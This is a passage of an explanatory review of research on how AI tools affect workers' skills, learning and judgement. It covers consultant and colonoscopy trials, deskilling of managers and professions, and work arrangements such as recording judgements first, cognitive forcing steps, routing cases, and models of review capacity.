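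Their last objection is that no developer has an incentive to make its product less accurate. They consider better pooling of what people learn a more promising remedy than a limit on accuracy. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, suggests that the design of the pool matters. In the model, systems trained on data about one topic or community improve what people learn, while replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one subject. For a company, this would favour separate tools for its specialisms over one assistant trained on everything, but the paper derives the result mathematically and does not test it in firms.

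### What people can do once the AI is gone

The collapse model does not cover the loss of individual skills, because each person in it works for one period and is then replaced. Trials have tested people's skills directly after they stop using AI.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do data science tasks outside their skills. Most had never written code. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in it. The other spent 20 minutes learning to use Stack Overflow and similar public resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction, which the researchers designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

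The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher in coding than those without it, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched professional data scientists in coding and statistics. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar subjects without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is on.

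The result shows a missing gain, not a loss. Both groups may have learned something, since the comparison group had practised too, and two 90-minute tasks leave little time for learning. The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve, so practice with the tool did not teach them when to rely on it. Wiles and colleagues report a sample of 573 consultants from a trial of 986, and they scored the work of the 487 who submitted it. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, the estimated gains could be too large or too small.

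In a smaller experiment, AI may have hindered learning. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some programmers AI help while they worked with an unfamiliar code library (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). *Brainrot* (2026) reports that among the 52 participants, those with AI understood the material less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster. People who used the AI passively did worst, but they may have differed in other ways, because Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to use it passively.

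Both experiments concern skills that people did not yet have. The best evidence on skills that professionals already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that season, a change in patients or some other trend could explain the fall, because the researchers did not assign AI at random.

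Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
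|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After adjustment for which doctor performed each examination, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is therefore still possible, but the experienced doctors' interval excludes one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted ratio was 0.69. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths and the Norwegian ratios are not adjusted for differences between patients.

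The doctors in the two studies also used AI differently. According to Scientific American, the Polish clinics had it on some days but not on others, so doctors may have searched less actively out of habit on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a whole phase, which gave them time to readjust. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Neither study tested these explanations.

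Spotting a polyp is mainly a matter of perception, and AI may affect reasoning differently. Margondai and colleagues cite older research on pilots, whose manual flying skills survived automation largely intact while their ability to track a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next got worse. For office knowledge work, much of the evidence is still self-report. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters described being reluctant or finding it difficult to work without AI, and one said of reviewing CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Such a recruiter may still have the skill but have stopped making the effort, which is the behaviour the collapse model is about.

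Longer trials with professionals would help separate the two. The registered trial *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* is designed to have junior and expert lawyers draft and critique patents with and without AI, then repeat the tests after three months.

### Whether managers lose practical wisdom

Lindebaum, Balasubramanian and colleagues extend the concern to managers. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), their article in the *Academy of Management Review* is about phronesis, the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. They argue that managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions, looking for other views and learning from what happens. They call the gradual loss of these abilities "epistemic de-skilling".

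The researchers also describe how AI could strengthen judgement. A manager who has to answer for a decision may use AI to challenge her assumptions and test alternatives. When the AI cannot properly explain its answer, she has to work out the reasons herself. The researchers expect this to take persistent effort, and to happen mostly where people must justify what they do.

This is a theory of how managers learn, and nobody has measured whether managers who use AI lose practical wisdom. The trial by Wiles and colleagues indirectly supports it, since people completed unfamiliar work without gaining knowledge they could show afterwards. But the trial tested technical questions with known answers, and practical wisdom mostly concerns judgement calls.

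Some evidence counts against the hopeful half of the theory. When asked to justify their choices, most analysts in the Greenfields trial repeated the agent's arguments. A manager who receives such arguments may never notice a gap she needs to fill, and if she has to justify her decision, she may only pass on the model's reasons. But the analysts had nothing at stake, and a manager who expects hard questions from a board may think further.

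### Who trains the next experts

A firm can lose knowledge even if its current staff forget nothing, because experts retire and may not be replaced. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that this is a problem for whole professions. A firm that cuts junior posts keeps all of the savings, but in ten years every firm will have fewer experts to hire. If it keeps training juniors instead, it pays for experts whom its competitors can recruit.

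Lovett adds that firms will still need those experts to check the AI's work. He expects the risk to be greatest where AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn from, and where schools cannot teach the same things. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners there learn mostly through physical practice. If AI became reliable enough to need no checking, the argument would no longer apply in this form.

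He presents the depletion of a profession as a prediction. He claims as established only that performing well with AI does not mean someone can perform well without it, and the trials of consultants and endoscopists support this. He thinks early employment studies from the United States, Britain and Germany suggest that the firms most exposed to AI are cutting entry-level jobs.

Such a decline would be hard to see from inside a firm. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers take plausible AI output as proof that the firm still has the skills to produce it, and so hire fewer people. The remaining experienced staff can keep catching the AI's errors, so the firm may not notice that it has too few people to replace them until they leave.

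## Which working arrangements improve joint judgement?

An organisation that depends on a few experienced people to catch its AI's errors can have staff record their own view before they see the AI's, add steps that make them stop and think, decide in advance which cases go to a person, or train staff and prescribe how they work with the AI. Each arrangement addresses a different failure, but researchers have tested few of them on professionals at work.

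### Recording one's own judgement first

Someone who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view to compare with it. Writing down a judgement beforehand prevents this and gives the firm a record it can use to check whether the AI's advice made decisions better or worse.

Experiments confirm that it matters whether people see an AI summary before or after the material it summarises. *First Impressions* (2026) compared people who saw an AI summary of customer reviews before reading the reviews with people who saw it afterwards. Negative summaries shown first influenced people most. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. This protects them from misleading summaries but may also lead them to ignore useful ones.

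Doctors who judge first accept some corrections from AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases alone and then saw an AI agent's suggestions. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but they sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Judging first is not always better, however. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored slightly higher than those who judged first.

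Having a prior view also gives limited protection on judgement calls. In the Greenfields trial, many analysts who had already taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed.

People can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell an AI can make its recommendations better or worse. A firm that wants an independent second opinion from an AI should therefore have staff record their own view where the AI cannot see it.

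Huang and colleagues build a protocol for accountants around this arrangement. The accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and signs a conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and rejected. Huang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on accountants, and they warn that someone who starts with a mistaken estimate may become attached to it.

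In this arrangement, the person does the whole task before the AI contributes anything, so the AI may improve the decision but can hardly save time. The radiologists at Urbanside worked in this order, and the tools saved no time in any of their departments.

### Steps that force people to think

Even people who form their own view may accept the AI's advice without thinking about it. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to counter this kind of habit, and designers of AI systems borrowed the idea under the name "cognitive forcing functions". An interface might delay the AI's answer, or require users to commit to their own answer first.

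*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that making people think about a decision before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the recommendation. But people tended to trust and like the systems less when the systems helped them perform better. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that the experiment covered 199 American adults and a single kind of decision, and measured only immediate effects.

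Later tests have given mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies (264 and 210 participants) in which people found the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Showing them only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The steps failed particularly with people who had a low need for cognition, who may be the ones a firm most wants to help.

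*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on tasks closer to office work. The study asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake. One group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

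Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. The group given those questions did accept the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, which accepted the most, and not with the group that had no extra step. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds that members of the assumptions group judged a draft correctly were less than half those of the group with no extra step (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore gives firms no good reason to add these questions.

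Forcing steps also add time to every case, including those the AI got right. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in how demanding the groups rated the work, but effort ratings do not measure how long a step takes.

Workers can also ask the AI to object to their ideas. Human Resources Director's *Want AI to make your workforce smarter?* (2026) describes research by Monideepa Tarafdar and colleagues on 45 knowledge workers at an American public university, which suggests that people who use AI to challenge their own ideas perform better. A professor planning a course, for example, might ask for five reasons why it could fail. Asking takes only a minute or two, but one study of 45 people is weak evidence that it works.

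### Deciding in advance who takes each case

Sometimes a person and an AI hinder each other, and it is best for them to work separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that nearly all X-rays should go to either the AI or a radiologist, working alone. Applying such a rule requires some way to tell beforehand which of them will do better on a case. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's own confidence can be a poor guide.

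The kind of work may be a better guide to how people and AI should share it. Huang and colleagues propose splitting a job wherever the test for accepting the result changes. When an AI extracts a loan balance, anyone can compare the figure with its source, so the AI can do most of the work and a person can check it. When the bank has to choose between two economic forecasts, no source can settle the choice, so a person leads and the AI acts as a critic. This split would prevent an agent that does the arithmetic for a loan-loss estimate from also choosing the weights unnoticed. But when two people applied the scheme to 20 invented cases, there were only 12 that both could place clearly in one category or the other. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves judgement.

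AI can also direct people's attention while leaving the decisions to them. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that scientific conferences use a language model to find papers near the line between acceptance and rejection and assign spare reviewers to them, since an extra opinion is most likely to change the outcome for those papers. The proposal rests on estimates of the benefit.

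Routing can save more time than any other arrangement, because people don't read the cases that go to the AI, apart from a sample checked for errors. The firm has to spend time on that sampling and on finding a reliable sign of which cases to send to the AI. Without such a sign, splitting the cases has little benefit. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team whose cases wait in a queue. They find that if the cases all look alike, the wait is shortest when either all or none of them go through the AI-assisted process.

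In one calculation, a case takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, it takes half an hour to review, plus an occasional long repair when an error slips through, for an average of 51 minutes. But the long repairs delay every case behind them, so cases wait longer with AI than without it unless doing every case by hand would take up more than about 76% of the team's time. The model has not been compared with data from a real workplace.

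### A protocol and a training course at Gap

Firms often respond to poor use of AI by prescribing a procedure or running a course. Farach, Cambon and colleagues' *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested both in a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, grouped in 194 pairs. All the researchers work for Microsoft, and everyone in the experiment could use its AI assistant, Copilot.

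Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its part of the company. Half the pairs did this in the morning and worked however they liked. The other half did it in the afternoon and had to meet by video, discuss the plan, and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Before this task, the morning group had standard training in Copilot's functions. The afternoon group had training that presented AI as a "thought partner", compared it to a smart intern, and had people practise refining its answers through conversation. The language model GPT-4o-mini graded the documents.

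| | Morning: own method, standard training | Afternoon: protocol, partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced no plan | 4.1% | 26.8% |
| Average score for plans (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length of plans | 740 words | 454 words |
| People who submitted no response of their own | 36.6% | 55.2% |
| Average score for individual responses (out of 20) | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Individual responses with full marks | 61.8% | 77.0% |

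The protocol seems to have done harm. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about the missing plans, the loss is between 3.3 and 7.0 points. The grader favoured long documents, which explains about a third of the gap. Many pairs could not carry out the protocol, and 23 of the 62 that reported how they had worked never managed to meet. But the 22 pairs that followed it as intended averaged only 12.5, compared with 17.2 for morning pairs. Farach and colleagues suggest that the meeting used up time that other pairs spent on the content, and that Copilot lacked the employees' knowledge of the company.

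The training had no clear effect. The groups' average scores differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. More of the afternoon group got full marks, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing that 68% of all responses had reached the maximum, and the many missing responses could account for the difference. The afternoon group's belief in experimenting with AI rose more during the second task, but its members had started that task with a lower opinion of AI, probably because the protocol had frustrated them, so the rise may just have been a recovery. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the experience of writing the plan, how helpful they found Copilot, or whether they intended to use AI in future.

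One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so time of day could explain some of these results. Farach and colleagues calculate that time of day would need an effect about three times the largest found in earlier research to explain the whole loss from the protocol, but technical problems that afternoon could also have contributed. The experiment took place on one day at one company. The researchers planted no errors, so the results do not show whether a protocol or a course would help people catch an AI's mistakes.

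A more direct form of training would have staff judge past cases and then give them outcome feedback. Support for this comes from re-analysed laboratory experiments. Staff would need time to work through the cases, and the firm would need time to establish the correct answers.

### Why a better AI can lower a team's output

Staff's beliefs about an AI's accuracy determine how long they spend checking its work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model this choice mathematically. They assume that workers know an AI's scale (the resources that go into it, such as model size, data and computing power) but may misjudge its capability, which also depends on how well the AI suits the task. In the model, people spend less time on each project as scale grows, so the team handles more work.

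In the model, a worker with a fixed number of hours sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews and corrects the result. Let *A* be the AI's capability and *t* the hours of review. The AI fails with probability e^(−A), and the worker fails to fix a bad result with probability e^(−t), so the project succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−A) × e^(−t) = 1 − e^(−(A + t))

The worker chooses *t* to complete as many successful projects as possible, but she bases that choice on her belief about the AI's capability. The table applies the formula to an invented worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project.

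| | AI is right | Worker believes it is right | Hours of her own work after set-up | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
| Weak AI, overestimated | 16% | 29% | 0.61 | 62 | 34 |
| Stronger AI, overestimated | 30% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Stronger AI, judged accurately | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 63 | 38 |

A stronger AI can lead a worker to stop checking, leaving her with fewer successes than she would have with a weaker AI or none. Qi and Wang prove that this happens over some range of scale whenever workers overestimate the AI by enough. If workers judge the AI accurately, a more capable one never reduces the number of successes. If they underestimate it, they still benefit from improvements, but less than they could.

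When overestimation causes a decline, the firm loses more than the worker because it also pays for each use of the AI. Qi and Wang consider two remedies. The firm can charge workers part of the cost of using AI, which encourages them to take on fewer projects and check each one for longer, or it can correct their beliefs. To correct their beliefs, the firm has to test the AI on its own cases. That takes experts' time, and the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied could not get clear answers even from its pilots.

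Qi and Wang derived their conclusion mathematically and have not tested it on workers. They also assume that people fix a strong AI's errors as easily as a weak one's. If a strong AI's errors are harder to spot, even a worker with accurate beliefs about the AI could check too little.

### Twice the drafts and the same reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check 60 AI drafts, or 30 minutes for each. One draft in five contains an error, and every 15 minutes of review halves the chance that an error remains. Three of the 12 errors therefore get through each week. Bartolucci and Vivo use the same kind of curve, in which fewer errors are found in each extra minute of review than in the one before.

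If the AI now produces 120 drafts and the reviewer's hours stay the same, she has 15 minutes for each. She misses half of the 24 errors, so 12 get through, four times as many as before, although output has only doubled. To let only three through, she would need 45 minutes per draft, or 90 hours in total.

She could instead spend longer checking fewer drafts and let the rest through unread. The table shows what share of all errors would have to be in the drafts she picks.

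| Drafts checked | Time on each | To let through 3 errors, as before | To let through 6 errors, the same rate as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 minutes | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60 | 30 minutes | Impossible | 100% |
| 40 | 45 minutes | 100% | 86% |
| 30 | 60 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 24 | 75 minutes | 90% | 77% |

If she picked 30 drafts at random, they would contain about 25% of the errors. To keep the number of errors the same, she needs a sign that identifies 30 drafts containing 93% of them. The firm could also wait for a better AI. If she continued to spend 15 minutes on every draft, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 20% to 5%, and the remaining errors would have to be no harder to find.

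Reliable signs of quality may become scarcer as AI improves. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models this for scientific journals, whose editors use visible features of a paper to decide how closely reviewers should examine it. These features become less reliable because AI can give a weak paper the same polish as a strong one. In the model, once AI passes a certain threshold, the time that reviewers volunteer and the stock of verified knowledge level off or fall, even if editors allocate reviewers as well as possible.

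Busy reviewers also have a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when drafts are queuing, each minute spent on one delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs delay against the risk of error will skip riskier drafts than she otherwise would. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, and the reviewer rationally checks less even though more drafts need checking. She goes from skipping drafts with less than about an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than 33%.

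*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of work stays above what reviewers can handle, and proposes limiting how much work enters review. It cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers that reviewers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. With a limit, the firm in the example would lose its extra output, since the reviewer would still pass only 60 drafts a week. The firm would still save the time its staff had spent writing those drafts, and could use some of it for review.
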